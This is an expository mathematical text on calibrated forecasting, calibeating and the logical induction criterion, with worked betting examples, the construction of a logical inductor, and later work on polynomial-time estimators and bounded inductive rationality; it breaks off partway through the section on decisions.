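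A procedure for building such predictions starts with any program and searches the class for a bettor who averages more than ε. Whenever it finds one, it raises the predictions where that bettor buys and lowers them where that bettor sells. Each correction brings the predictions closer to the true probabilities, so the procedure stops after O(1/ε²) corrections. If each bettor is a circuit of size s, the final program needs a circuit of size only about s/ε², however complicated the true probabilities are. Finding the successful bettor can still be slow, since the simplest method is to try every bettor in the class.

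At the third level, the predictions can be far harder to compute than the tests. Suppose the outcomes depend on how many groups of k mutual friends various networks contain. A tester can count groups of four quickly if it has the number of groups of three among each person's friends. It can take those numbers from the program's own predictions, use them to check the predictions about groups of four, and then use those to check groups of five. Each check takes little computing time, but a program that passes them all must solve the hardest problem in the chain.

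This argument assumes that the time needed to count groups of k friends among n people grows at least as fast as n raised to some fixed multiple of k. Faster counting methods are consistent with the assumption as long as the exponent still grows in proportion to k. Dwork and colleagues also prove a weaker result that needs only the assumption behind Fortnow and Vohra's second test. They argue that the difference between the second and third levels is a reason to let auditors query risk-prediction programs, such as those used in courts.

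### Calibrated and uninformative

Foster and Hart (2023) compare two forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One forecasts 100 percent on rainy days and 0 percent on dry days, while the other always forecasts 50 percent. Both are perfectly calibrated. A bettor who can recognize odd-numbered days would ruin the second forecaster, but that forecaster passes if the class of tests does not include a rule that distinguishes odd-numbered days from even ones.

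The Brier score, the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, does distinguish them. It is 0 for the first forecaster and 0.25 for the second. The score is the sum of a calibration error and a refinement error. The refinement error is the score a forecaster would get after replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on the days it was given. In the table of 20 days, the calibration error is 0.02 and the refinement error is 0.205, so the score is 0.225. Because a forecaster can always make the calibration error small without knowing anything, Foster and Hart, in *Calibeating*, recommend judging expertise by the whole score.

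Limited computing time can hide the same lack of information. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, half of a population is certain to have an outcome and the other half is certain not to, but no efficient observer can tell the halves apart. A prediction of 50 percent for everyone passes every efficient test, but an exploiter with enough time to separate the halves makes 50 pence a share. Testers may also lack data rather than time, since no amount of computing on a person's genome will reveal whether that person can repay a loan.

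A badly calibrated forecaster can be very informative. If someone gives a 90 percent chance of rain before every dry day and a 10 percent chance before every wet one, anyone who notices the pattern can predict the weather from the forecasts. Foster and Hart's "calibeating" method uses such patterns by forecasting the frequency of rain so far on days when the original forecaster gave the same forecast. After a few days, it replaces that forecaster's 90 percent with something near 0 and the 10 percent with something near 100. It needs only a running average for each forecast value.

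Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, ask whether such guarantees depend on measuring errors by their squares. They consider proper scoring rules, under which a forecaster minimizes its expected penalty by reporting the true probability. Calibration carries over to every bounded proper rule without changing the forecasting method. Calibeating does not carry over in general, but the running-average method still achieves it for all rules whose penalties change smoothly enough with the forecast. In related work that they describe, Chen, Huang, Jordan and Luo (2026) prove convergence rates for calibeating methods under general proper rules.

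The calibration result applies to practical decisions because every decision based on forecasts has its own scoring rule. Suppose a shop puts out umbrellas whenever the forecast is above 0.6, because below that the effort isn't worthwhile. On the days in the table with a forecast of 0.7, it rained only half the time, so the shop would have done better to leave the umbrellas in the storeroom. If the forecasts are calibrated, no fixed change in how the shop responds to a given forecast would have noticeably improved its average result. It could still have done much better with a more informative forecaster. Calibeating doesn't provide one if the original forecaster always says 50 percent, because it then forecasts the overall frequency of rain every day.

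## The logical induction criterion and how it is met

A bet on tomorrow's rain can be settled the next day, but a bet on a mathematical claim may have to wait years for a proof, or one may never come. A proof of one claim can also settle others. An agent that prices such bets has to quote prices long before anyone can settle them. An exploiter can profit when those prices are inconsistent with the logical relations between claims, as well as when they don't match how often claims of a given kind turn out to be true.

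Garrabrant and colleagues proposed the logical induction criterion in 2016 as a standard for such an agent. Roughly, it requires that no polynomial-time trading strategy can win an unlimited amount from the agent while risking only a limited amount. An agent that meets the criterion is called a logical inductor. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) presents the criterion as a weaker version of the ban on Dutch books, a change that Hacking and the philosopher Ellery Eells had both called for.

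### Prices, proofs and the worlds that remain

The agent posts a price between 0 and 1 for each sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and revises its prices every day. Garrabrant and colleagues picture a spreadsheet with a row for each sentence and a column for each day, where the agent fills in column n on day n. Each column records what the agent believes that day, as distinct from what it could work out with more effort. For example, most people know at once that 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 is even, but they would have to count to tell whether a sum of fifty-three ones is even.

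A deductive process settles the bets. It is a growing list of proved sentences that a program can produce, and no sentence is ever removed. Dₙ is the list on day n. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) with a proof of at most n characters.

A world assigns true or false to every sentence. The worlds that remain on day n are those that make everything in Dₙ true and obey the truth-table rules for "and", "or" and "not", so none of them makes a sentence and its negation both true. But a remaining world may make both "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7" and "the 87,653rd digit of π is even" true until Dₙ contains enough to exclude it. The logical laws for "all" and "some" also constrain worlds only through the sentences in Dₙ.

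This test is much weaker than consistency with arithmetic, and it has to be, because no program can decide the latter for an arbitrary sentence. An agent can apply the weaker test to any finite set of sentences by checking their truth tables. The list of possible worlds is not fixed in advance, as it was in de Finetti's theorem, but starts out far too long and shrinks as proofs come in.

### Traders and the double negation

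A trader is a program that takes the day's number, n, and writes an order for that day. It must finish in time polynomial in n, so it can run for longer each day. The order is a formula that turns prices into numbers of shares. For example, "buy 0.8 − p shares of φ" means buying 0.3 of a share if φ costs 50 pence today and selling 0.1 if it costs 90. The formula can use today's and earlier prices of any sentences. It can combine them with fixed numbers by adding, multiplying, taking the larger of two values, and dividing by anything that is at least 1. These operations are all continuous, so a small enough change in prices makes only a small change in the order.

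The agent sees the formula before it sets the day's prices, so it can work out in advance how the trader's order will respond to them. In de Finetti's setup, the exploiter chooses its bets after seeing the prices.

One of the paper's examples is a trader that compares a sentence φ with its double negation, ¬¬φ ("it is not the case that φ is false"). If φ costs p and ¬¬φ costs q, the trader's order is

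- buy q − p shares of φ;
- buy p − q shares of ¬¬φ.

Suppose φ costs 60 pence and ¬¬φ costs 70. The trader buys a tenth of a share in φ for 6 pence and sells a tenth of a share in ¬¬φ for 7. The two sentences have the same truth value in every remaining world, so the payouts cancel and the trader keeps a penny. If p and q are the prices of φ and ¬¬φ in pounds, the trader's profit is (q − p)², which is never negative and doesn't depend on what φ means.

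If the prices stay 10 pence apart, the trader makes a penny a day forever. If they are 1/n of a pound apart on day n, its total profit never reaches £1.65. But if φ is the cheaper sentence every day, another trader could buy one whole share of φ and sell one of ¬¬φ each day, for a total profit of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … pounds, which grows without limit. An inductor's prices for the two sentences therefore have to converge faster than 1/n.

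The profit depends on the truth-table rules. *Market Logic I*, a later restatement of the framework, points out that the framework assumes these rules, so an inductor's prices coming to resemble classical probabilities is not an independent argument for classical logic. It mentions an unpublished version by Sam Eisenstat based on intuitionistic logic, which does not treat a sentence and its double negation as equivalent. In that version, the prices of a sentence and its negation need not add up to 1.

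### What counts as exploitation

A trader's net worth on day n in a given world is the cash it has received minus the cash it has paid, plus £1 for every share it holds in a sentence that is true in that world, minus £1 for every such share it has sold. The trader exploits the agent if the values of its net worth, across every day n and every world that remains on day n, have a lower bound but no upper bound. An agent satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a given deductive process, if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

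Suppose an agent prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 pence every day, a trader buys one share a day, and the sentence joins the list of proved sentences on day 10. After nine days the trader has spent £4.50, and in some remaining worlds the shares are worthless. Day 10 rules out those worlds. The trader's ten shares are now worth £1 each in every remaining world, so its net worth is £5 and rises by 50 pence a day from then on. Its net worth therefore never falls below −£4.50 and has no upper bound.

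A trader can also exploit an agent through sentences that nobody ever proves. Suppose "φ or ψ" is provable but neither φ nor ψ is. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 pence each and ten of ψ at 30 pence each, for £5 in total. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list, at least one set of shares pays £10 in every remaining world, so the trader is at least £5 ahead. It can repeat the purchase as long as the prices stay the same.

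Neither exploitation nor a sure loss implies the other. A trader can exploit an agent without a guaranteed profit on any day, because the trader's net worth only has to be high in some world that the deductive process has not ruled out. Suppose the process never proves or refutes a sentence, and the agent's price for it keeps halving. A trader buys one share at 50 pence, one at 25, one at 12.5 and so on. It never spends more than £1 in total, but the number of shares it owns grows without limit, and there is always a remaining world where they all pay out.

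Conversely, an agent can suffer sure losses for years and still be an inductor if it then corrects its prices for good, as the agent that lost 10 pence a day for a year did. The criterion requires only that each polynomial-time trader with limited losses also has limited winnings, and no single limit has to cover every trader. The condition on losses excludes traders who double their stake after every lost bet, because their debt can grow without limit before they win.

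### The sentence about its own price

The ban on sudden jumps in a trader's order exists because some sentences refer to the agent's own prices. Let χ be the sentence "the price of χ on day n is below 50 pence". Gödel's diagonal lemma, a standard construction in logic, lets us write such a sentence in the language of arithmetic for each day. If the price is below 50 pence, χ is true and a share is worth £1; otherwise, χ is false and a share is worth nothing.

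A trader allowed to jump could profit from χ by buying below 50 pence and selling otherwise, as the exploiter did with the adversary who controlled the weather. Because the agent's own price determines the outcome here, the trader would win every day without an adversary's help, and no logical inductor could exist.

As in the defensive forecasting of Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, a trader whose orders change continuously with the price trades nothing at some price between those at which it buys and those at which it sells. Suppose it buys 100 × (0.5 − p) shares at prices between 49 and 51 pence, where p is the price in pounds. At exactly 50 pence, the price is badly wrong because χ is false and the shares are worthless, but the trader makes no profit because it buys no shares. At 49.99 pence, χ is true and the trader gains 50.01 pence per share, but it buys only a hundredth of a share, so its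 profit is about half a penny.

Traders can switch from buying to selling over a narrower range each day, so the agent has to bring its price closer and closer to 50 pence. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an inductor does this for every threshold between 0 and 1. If the threshold is 80 pence, the price of each day's sentence converges to 80 pence, and polynomial-time traders find no way to profit by guessing which side of the threshold it will fall on. The paper compares this to being told that a brain scanner will read your mind at ten tomorrow. You are asked how likely it is that you will give this very claim a probability below 80 percent at that moment. Becoming confident in either answer would make that answer wrong, because the claim is about the probability you give it.

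*Market Logic I* relaxes the ban slightly by letting a trader switch sharply from buying to selling at 50 pence, provided that at exactly 50 pence the trader will accept any order between the two. The agent can then choose among those orders.

### Building an inductor

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for every deductive process, some program satisfies the criterion. Their program merges all the traders into one, much as the construction of a random sequence merged all the fast bettors. It then sets prices at which the merged trader cannot win more than a tiny amount.

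1. List the traders by pairing every program with every polynomial. A program that hasn't produced a valid order when its polynomial's time is up trades nothing that day. Every polynomial-time trader is somewhere on this list.
2. Let trader k start on day k. Only n traders are then active on day n. Missing its first few days costs a trader at most a fixed sum, which can't turn unlimited winnings into limited ones.
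3. Cap each trader's losses. Make a copy of every trader with a cap of £1, another with a cap of £2, and so on.
4. Add up the orders of all the copies, giving the copy of trader k with a cap of £b a weight of 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ.
5. Find prices at which this combined trader gains at most £1/2ⁿ on day n, in every world.

The cap in step 3 works by shrinking orders. Suppose a copy with a cap of £1 has spent 70 pence on shares that would be worthless in some remaining world. It has 30 pence left to lose, so if it orders a share at 60 pence, it gets half a share. Once it has lost the full £1 in some world that remained at the time, it stops trading for good.

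The program needs copies with every cap because nobody knows in advance how much a successful trader must risk before it succeeds. The trader that bought "1 + 1 = 2" every day was £4.50 down at its worst. A copy with a cap of £1 would have stopped after two purchases, but a copy with a cap of £5 would have traded as the original did. There are infinitely many caps, but on any day all the copies with large enough caps place the same order, so the program can combine their weights and finish the sum.

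As with the combined bettor, limiting the combined trader's winnings also limits each member's winnings. Suppose trader 3 exploits the agent and needs a cap of £5 to do it. The copy of trader 3 with that cap has a weight of 1/2⁸, or 1/256, and 1/256 of its winnings still grows without limit. The other copies can reduce this by at most £2, because the caps times the weights add up to £2. The combined trader would therefore exploit the agent too. But its total winnings are less than ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = £1 (step 5), so no trader on the list can exploit the agent.

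The same sum also limits what each copy can win. The combined trader is never more than £1 ahead and the other copies together never lose more than £2, so one copy's winnings multiplied by its weight stay below £3. For trader 20 with a cap of £1, the weight is 1/2²¹ and the limit is about £6.3 million. Traders further down the list have higher limits.

Step 5 uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. It applies a rule that adjusts any list of prices for the sentences that the combined trader might trade. The rule raises each price by the number of shares the trader would buy at those prices, or lowers it by the number the trader would sell, but stops at 0 and 1. The trader's orders vary continuously with the prices, so the adjusted prices do too. Brouwer's theorem states that any continuous rule that moves the points of a solid cube within the cube, in any number of dimensions, leaves at least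 one point where it was. So the rule leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader either doesn't trade a given sentence, buys it at £1 or sells it at £0, so it can't gain.

Defensive forecasting uses the same argument for a single price, and Brouwer's theorem extends it to many linked sentences at once. The exact prices may not be fractions, so the program tries lists of fractions until it finds a list of prices at which the combined trader gains at most £1/2ⁿ in every world. Checking a list takes a finite number of steps, because only the truth values of the traded sentences matter.

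The price-setting step doesn't use what has been proved. It limits the trader's gain in every world, including those the deductive process has excluded. Proofs affect the prices only through the caps. Once "1 + 1 = 2" has been proved, it is true in every remaining world, so buying it can't lose money and a trader's cap no longer shrinks its order to buy. A trader that keeps selling the sentence loses money in every remaining world until it reaches its cap and has to stop. The buyers then push the price towards £1.

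### A market with one or two traders

Suppose the double-negation trader is the only one. At prices of 60 pence for φ and 70 for ¬¬φ, it would buy 0.1 of a share in φ and sell 0.1 in ¬¬φ, so the adjustment raises φ to 70 and lowers ¬¬φ to 60. Applying it again swaps the prices back. Repeating the adjustment would swap them forever, so the program searches for a fixed point instead. The fixed points are all the pairs of equal prices, such as 50 and 50 or 90 and 90.

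If we add a second trader that buys 0.8 − p shares of φ and never trades ¬¬φ, net orders for both sentences are zero only when each is priced at 80 pence. The second trader values φ, and the first uses only the rule that double negations cancel, so together they give ¬¬φ a sensible price.

When traders disagree, their bets can also determine the price. *Market Logic I* gives an example (with cents changed here to pence) in which Alice has 70 pence to spend on a claim and Bob has 30 pence to bet against it. The agent sets the price at 70 pence. Alice buys one share and Bob sells one, and the 70 pence he receives, added to his own 30, covers the £1 he will owe if the claim is true. The agent takes no risk because it owes Alice the same amount that Bob owes it, whether or not the claim is true.

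Over several days, the caps shift the price towards the traders who have been right. Suppose a new sentence appears every day, the deductive process settles it the next day, and every one turns out to be true. The first trader buys 0.8 − p shares and has a weight of ½. The second buys 0.2 − p shares and has a weight of ¼. Each has a cap of £1. Their combined order is

½(0.8 − p) + ¼(0.2 − p),

which is zero at a price of 60 pence. At that price the first trader buys 0.2 of a share and the second sells 0.4. When the sentence proves true, the first gains 8 pence and the second loses 16. Multiplied by their weights, these are a gain and a loss of 4 pence, so the combined trader breaks even.

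After six days the second trader has lost 96 pence. On day 7 it can risk only another 4, so its order shrinks and the price rises to about 73 pence. It loses those 4 pence, reaches its cap and stops trading. From day 8 the price is 80 pence.

The price would then stay at 80 however many more sentences proved true, because the first trader neither buys nor sells at that price. The full list also includes a trader that buys 1 − p shares. If it joined with a weight of ⅛, the price would rise to 84 pence. The first trader would then sell true sentences and lose a little every day until it too reached its cap. After that the price would be £1.

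### Why the inductor needs more time than the traders

This program is extremely slow. On day n it has to run up to n traders, and their time limits come from larger and larger polynomials, so no single polynomial bounds them all. It then has to search for prices. Even with ten sentences priced to the nearest penny, there are about 10²⁰ possible price lists, and testing one list can mean checking 1,024 combinations of truth values.

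Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the program finishes each day's work, but they give no formula for how long it takes. The time depends on the order in which the program lists the traders and tries the fractions, and they don't specify that order. They call the running time "abysmal" and do not intend the program for practical use.

A better program could be faster, but no inductor for a theory that can describe computer programs can run in polynomial time. If one did, a trader could run the inductor's program to find the day's price for that day's sentence χ before writing its order. If the price is going to be below 50 pence, the trader writes "buy one share", and otherwise "sell one share". Neither order depends on the price, so neither has a jump, and the trader wins at least 50 pence each time. It can wait until the deductive process has settled one bet before making the next, so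 it never risks more than £1 and would exploit the inductor. The plan fails against the actual program because a polynomial-time trader runs out of time before it has worked out the price, but a trader with enough time to run the inductor could carry it out.

*Logical Predictors Cannot Dominate Their Own Complexity Class* proves a similar result for programs that predict a sequence of bits. Suppose the nth bit looks random to any program that runs for fewer than 2ⁿ × g(n) steps, where g(n) is the number of times that 2 divides n. A predictor that takes 3 × 2ⁿ steps has to guess the bits whose position is a multiple of 16. A predictor that takes a few times longer can compute half of those bits, those at positions 16, 48, 80 and so on. The two running times differ only by a constant factor, which complexity theory usually ignores. But a bettor who follows the slower predictor and gets even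 odds from the faster one doubles its money at each of those positions.

The criterion can be stated for classes other than polynomial-time traders, and the construction works for any class that a program can list, such as linear-time traders. An inductor that is safe from one class is also safe from every smaller class. *Logical Inductors Contain Logical Inductors Over Other Complexity Classes* shows that an inductor's prices on widely spaced days also form an inductor for larger classes. For example, no exponential-time trader can exploit the subsequence of an ordinary inductor's prices on days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, where the nth price comes on day 2^(2ⁿ). If one could, a polynomial-time trader could exploit the original inductor by making the same trades on those days and none on the others. By day 2^(2ⁿ), the polynomial-time trader has enough time to do n days' worth of exponential-time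 work. The drawback is a long wait between prices, since the fifth price in the subsequence comes on day 4,294,967,296.

More computing time cannot give an inductor a schedule for learning every theorem. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for a theory such as Peano arithmetic, no program can take any theorem and any threshold below £1 and compute a day after which the theorem's price will stay above that threshold. Such a program could be used to decide which sentences are theorems, which no program can do for Peano arithmetic. Given a sentence, one would search for a proof and, at the same time, for a day when the price was below a threshold that it should have passed by then if the sentence were a theorem. An inductor's price for a sentence that isn't a theorem always settles below £1, so one of the two searches would succeed.

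## What logical inductors gain and what stays open

The logical induction criterion only limits what polynomial-time traders can win, and has no explicit requirements about learning or the laws of probability. Garrabrant and colleagues derive many other properties from it. To prove that an inductor's prices have a given property, they usually assume the prices lack it and describe a trader who could then exploit the inductor, which contradicts the criterion.

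### Prices that settle down

An inductor's price for any sentence converges. If it didn't, it would keep crossing some gap forever, for example by falling below 40 pence and then rising above 60, and a trader could exploit this.

1. It buys when the price is low and sells when the price is high, but never holds more than one share. A trader that bought and sold 10 shares, then 100, then 1,000 would profit every time, but the amount at risk would grow without limit.
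2. Its orders must not jump, so it starts buying at 45 pence and completes its share by the time the price reaches 40. It starts selling at 55 and has sold everything by 60.
3. Each full swing in the price therefore earns it at least 10 pence.
4. It never has more than 45 pence of its own money at stake. Its profits are in cash, which is worth the same in every world, so with endless swings its net worth has no upper bound.

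This trader does not need to know what the sentence means, and nobody ever has to prove or refute it.

The settled prices are also coherent. Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that prices are coherent if theorems settle at £1, refutable sentences settle at zero, and the price of "φ or ψ" settles at the sum of the prices of φ and ψ whenever the two cannot both be true. If two such sentences settled at 30 and 40 pence and "φ or ψ" settled at 80, a trader could sell "φ or ψ" and buy both φ and ψ every day, making about 10 pence each time. The trader would have to start after the prices had nearly settled and the deductive process had ruled out φ and ψ both being true. Nobody may know when that is, but some program has a late enough day written into it, and the criterion covers every polynomial-time program.

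### Believing theorems before their proofs arrive

Coherence in the limit is easy to achieve for theorems alone, since an agent could price every sentence at zero until somebody proved it. An inductor does better because it can learn to price theorems correctly before they are proved. For example, a slow program might output 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although no general proof of this exists. For each n, running the program proves the sentence "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2", but the run might not finish until day 2ⁿ. The inductor's price for the nth sentence on day n still converges to £1. If that price were below 90 pence infinitely often, a trader could buy one share, wait for the proof, collect £1 and then repeat this with the next sentence priced below 90 pence.

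The result holds for any sequence of theorems that a polynomial-time program can write down, however long their proofs are. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas to start trusting the rest.

Prices also come to respect logical relations between sentences that are still undecided. Suppose seven new sentences appear every day, and exactly three are true, but there is no quick way to tell which. The seven prices will come to add up to about £3, because otherwise a trader could profit by buying or selling one share of each and waiting.

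If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the inductor's price for "Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols" converges to £1 for any computable function f. But its price for the claim that no such proof of any length exists converges to a value strictly between zero and £1, because Peano arithmetic can neither prove nor refute that claim. Gaifman wanted confidence in a general claim to approach certainty as its confirmed instances accumulate. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable method can combine this with coherence in the limit.

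### Pricing distant digits of π

Many sentences follow no pattern that a fast program can find. For example, let A(n) be the Ackermann function, which grows so quickly that A(3) is 61 and A(4) has far too many digits to write out, and let the nth sentence be "the A(n)th digit of π is a 7". The sentence is short, but nobody can compute the digit by day n.

The theorem about such sentences uses selection rules like those in Dawid's work on calibration. A rule gives each sentence a weight from 0 (not selected) to 1 (fully selected). It can use anything a polynomial-time program can work out by day n, and the weights can also depend on the prices, provided they vary continuously with them. The sentences are pseudorandom with frequency 1/10 if, for every rule whose weights add up to infinity, the fraction of the total weight that falls on true sentences converges to a tenth. The price of the nth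 sentence on day n then converges to 10 pence.

To prove this, suppose that the price is below 8 pence infinitely often.

1. A trader buys shares on days when the price is below 9 pence. It buys more as the price falls, up to its full order at 8 pence.
2. It limits its open bets to one share in total. Checking whether the deductive process has settled an old bet may take too long, so the trader spends a limited time on the check each day and treats the bet as open until a check succeeds. It may treat a settled bet as open, but never the reverse.
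3. The deductive process settles every sentence eventually, and the checks eventually succeed. The trader can therefore keep buying, and the total number of shares it buys grows without limit.
4. The trader's purchases are themselves a selection rule of the permitted kind, so a tenth of its shares pay £1 in the long run. If it has bought 10,000 shares and 1,000 of them pay, it has spent at most £900 and collected £1,000.
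5. Its average profit approaches at least a penny a share, while its open bets never put more than a few pence at risk. Any early run of bad luck costs it only a finite amount, so it exploits the inductor.

A similar trader sells whenever the price is too high, and the argument works for any gap, however small. The theorem about sequences of theorems is the special case where the frequency is 1.

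The result for π depends on the assumption that no efficient rule can pick out a biased subset, which the theorem does not prove. If the sentences were true 15 percent of the time for odd n and 5 percent for even n, the overall frequency would still be 10 percent, but the prices would converge to 15 and 5 pence. If only a slower program could separate the two groups, the prices would stay near 10 pence, and a trader with enough time to run that program could profit. Once the deductive process reaches a particular digit, the price of the sentence about it moves to zero or £1.

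An inductor's prices can be reasonable even when its record looks terrible. In one of the paper's examples, sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. All the sentences in a cluster are true or all are false, depending on whether some remote digit of π is even. If the fourth cluster is true and the fifth is false, at least 90 percent of the first 1,111 sentences are true, but at least 90 percent of the first 11,111 are false. The overall frequency may never settle, so the basic theorem does not apply. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a stronger version that considers only rules that space out their selections enough for earlier answers to arrive. It shows that the sentences' prices still converge to 50 pence if the digits are as hard to predict as they seem.

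### Trusting later prices

A sentence can also refer to the inductor's price on a later day. If φ costs 40 pence today and the inductor's prices imply an expected price of 60 next month, a trader can buy φ now and sell bets on next month's price. Over time, the inductor's current price therefore comes to match its current expectation of the later price.

This alone does not amount to trust. Garrabrant and colleagues describe an agent with credence 0.5 in φ who is certain that its later credence will be 0 if φ is true and 1 if φ is false. The later credence is 0.5 on average, which matches its current credence, but the agent expects it to be as wrong as possible.

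An inductor also satisfies a stronger condition, which is roughly that its present credence in φ, given that φ's later price will be above 80 pence, must be at least 0.8. Suppose that "the later price of φ will be above 80 pence" costs 50 pence today, and that "φ is true and its later price will be above 80 pence" costs 30 pence. The implied credence is 30/50, or 0.6. A trader buys one share of the second sentence for 30 pence and sells 0.8 of a share of the first for 40 pence, which leaves it 10 pence ahead. If the later price is 80 pence or less, neither sentence pays anything. If it is higher, the trader sells a share of φ for more than 80 pence, which covers what it owes on the first sentence. Its share of the second sentence then pays whatever it owes on φ, so the trader keeps at least 10 pence in every case.

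The trader's later sale jumps from nothing to a full share at 80 pence. The rules forbid this jump, so a trader has to phase the sale in. The theorem therefore replaces the sharp condition "above 80 pence" with a gradual one. The sharp version would be wrong for some sentences. For example, if φ is the sentence "the later price of φ will be below 80 pence", then learning that the later price will be above 80 pence shows that φ is false.

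### What can go wrong on a particular day

All these theorems guarantee that, for any margin of error, the price of each day's sentence eventually stays within that margin, but they don't give the day when this begins. No program can compute a learning schedule that works for every theorem. Researchers don't yet know how a particular inductor's running time trades off against its speed of learning.

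The limits on traders' winnings do little to bound how long theorems can stay underpriced. Trader 20's limit of about £6.3 million, for example, allows about 63 million successful bets on underpriced theorems if each gains 10 pence. The trader in the simple proof also waits for each bet to pay before making another. If the proof of the nth sentence arrives on day 2ⁿ, a bet made on day 20 pays on day 1,048,576, and the next bet, made that day, pays on a day whose number has more than 300,000 digits. Garrabrant and colleagues note that cleverer traders would exploit the mispricing faster, but give no useful bound for those traders either.

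Prices on a given day can also be incoherent. An inductor provably remains an inductor if its prices are changed on any finite number of days. If every price were set to zero on day 23, an exploiter could buy a sentence and its negation for nothing that day and be sure of £1. So no finite record of prices can show whether an agent meets the criterion.

Such errors can arise without tampering. An inductor that hasn't yet learned how "and" works for two particular sentences might price "φ and ψ" at 12 pence and ψ at 1 penny on day 17. An exploiter who sells the first and buys the second is guaranteed at least 11 pence.

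The inductor that Garrabrant and colleagues construct is open to a Dutch book every day. It prices only the finitely many sentences that its active traders mention and gives every other sentence a price of zero. An exploiter who sees the day's list can write down a tautology that isn't on it, buy a share for nothing and be certain of £1, the largest guaranteed profit possible per share. This does not violate the criterion, because a trader has to name its sentences before it sees the day's prices. If a polynomial-time program produces the tautologies in advance, the inductor's traders include one that buys them, and its orders eventually correct their prices.

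An inductor's properties also depend on the trader class. An inductor that is safe only from linear-time traders may miss patterns that take n² steps to find. Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time partly for mathematical convenience, since combining polynomial-time programs in ordinary ways gives another polynomial-time program.

A user also can't direct an inductor's computing time toward sentences related to a chosen question, such as Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes). The theorems about inductors don't guarantee sensible answers about what would follow if a proved statement were false.

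### Judging estimates by their average error

In *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, Kosoy (2016) proposes a different standard for an agent with limited computing power, in work that Alexander Appel later joined. A polynomial-time program estimates the answers to questions drawn from a fixed probability distribution. This estimator is optimal if no other polynomial-time program has an average squared error that is lower by more than an amount that shrinks towards zero as the questions get larger.

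For example, suppose the answer to 60 percent of a set of yes-or-no questions is yes. A program that always estimates 0.6 has an average squared error of 0.24. If a quick test divides the questions into two equal groups, with 90 percent yes in one and 30 percent in the other, estimates of 0.9 and 0.3 reduce the error to 0.15. These estimates are optimal if no polynomial-time program can find a further pattern, even though a program with unlimited time could answer every question correctly.

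An estimator is optimal in this sense exactly when no polynomial-time bettor can make a noticeable average profit from it. If a polynomial-time bettor who trades at most one share per question at the estimated prices makes an average profit of ε, then adding ε times the bettor's order to each estimate lowers the average squared error by at least ε². Conversely, if a rival program's average squared error is lower by δ, a bettor can make an average profit of at least δ/2 by buying a number of shares equal to the rival's estimate minus the original one (and selling if this is negative). In the example, the rival's error is lower by 0.09, and the bettor makes an average profit of 0.09 by buying 0.3 of a share in the first group and selling 0.3 in the second.

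Kosoy shows that optimal estimators behave much like expected values in ordinary probability theory, and the betting version also helps explain why. If the estimates for two mutually exclusive answers often failed to add up to the estimate for "one or the other", a bettor could profit from the difference.

An optimal estimator runs in polynomial time, which a logical inductor for arithmetic cannot do. But someone has to specify the estimator's distribution of questions, and a low average error does not guarantee accuracy on questions that the distribution rarely produces. A logical inductor needs no such distribution and also prices sentences about its own prices, but it may take an extremely long time to price them well.

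Another line of research estimates mathematical quantities from arguments about their structure. It started with a 2022 proposal by Christiano and colleagues to treat two expressions as independent unless some argument connects them. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) calls this approach deductive. It calls logical induction inductive because an inductor gives more weight to algorithms that have done well so far. For example, an inductor prices a bet on a remote digit of π at 10 pence because of traders' success on earlier digits, whereas a heuristic estimator would need an argument for the probability 1/10.

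### Later variants

The framework extends beyond arithmetic. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest replacing some sentences with claims about the pixels in a webcam feed, so that one market would learn about both mathematics and the camera's surroundings. A later paper, *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024), examines how bets pay out. If a share paid only when somebody proved its sentence, prices would forecast provability, and shares in a sentence that nobody could prove or refute would be worthless, as would shares in its negation. Valuing shares in every world not yet ruled out avoids this and makes the two prices add up to £1 in the limit. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) moves from pricing sentences to choosing actions.

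Much less work seems to exist on running these markets in practice. In 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues proposed an experiment that would combine a narrow subject, very fast traders, and approximate methods for finding stable prices, to see whether such a program would learn to respect logical patterns. Few tests of this kind appear to have been published. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, still presents the original framework as one way to assign probabilities to unproved statements.

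## Decisions by agents with limited computing power

An agent needs more than prices that no trader can exploit to decide what to do. It eventually learns the outcome of a bet on a digit of π whether or not it takes the bet, so it can find out whether its price was right. But when it chooses between two jobs, it never learns what the job it turned down would have paid.

Suppose an agent can take either £5 or £10 every day. It uses a logical inductor to price what it would receive from each choice, then takes the one with the higher price. On days when it takes the £5, the market cancels all bets about what would have happened if it had taken the £10. A trader with most of the market's money can therefore hold the price of the £10 choice at zero without losing a bet, and the agent takes the £5 forever. Oesterheld and colleagues credit Garrabrant with pointing out that choosing by an inductor's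 prices fails for reasons like this. The agent could sometimes choose at random, but if it does so on a fixed share of days, it never stops losing money on those days.

An agent's choice may also affect what its options are worth. In the "simplified adversarial offer", one option pays 50 pence. The other pays £1 if the agent's program, run on this same problem, takes the 50 pence, and otherwise pays nothing. A logically omniscient agent would know its choice in advance. If it knew it would take the 50 pence, the other option would be worth £1 and it would take that instead. If it knew it would take the other option, that option would be worth nothing and it would take the 50 pence. So no logically omniscient agent can always take the best option here.

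### Recommendations and promises

The theory of bounded inductive rationality concerns an agent that faces an endless series of decisions. Each round it chooses an option, announces an estimate of the reward, and then receives a reward between £0 and £1. It never sees what the other options would have paid.

A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option each round and promises a reward for it. The theory fixes a class of hypotheses, such as all those that run within a given time limit, and places two requirements on the agent.

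1. **No overestimation.** In the long run, the agent's average estimate must not exceed its average reward.
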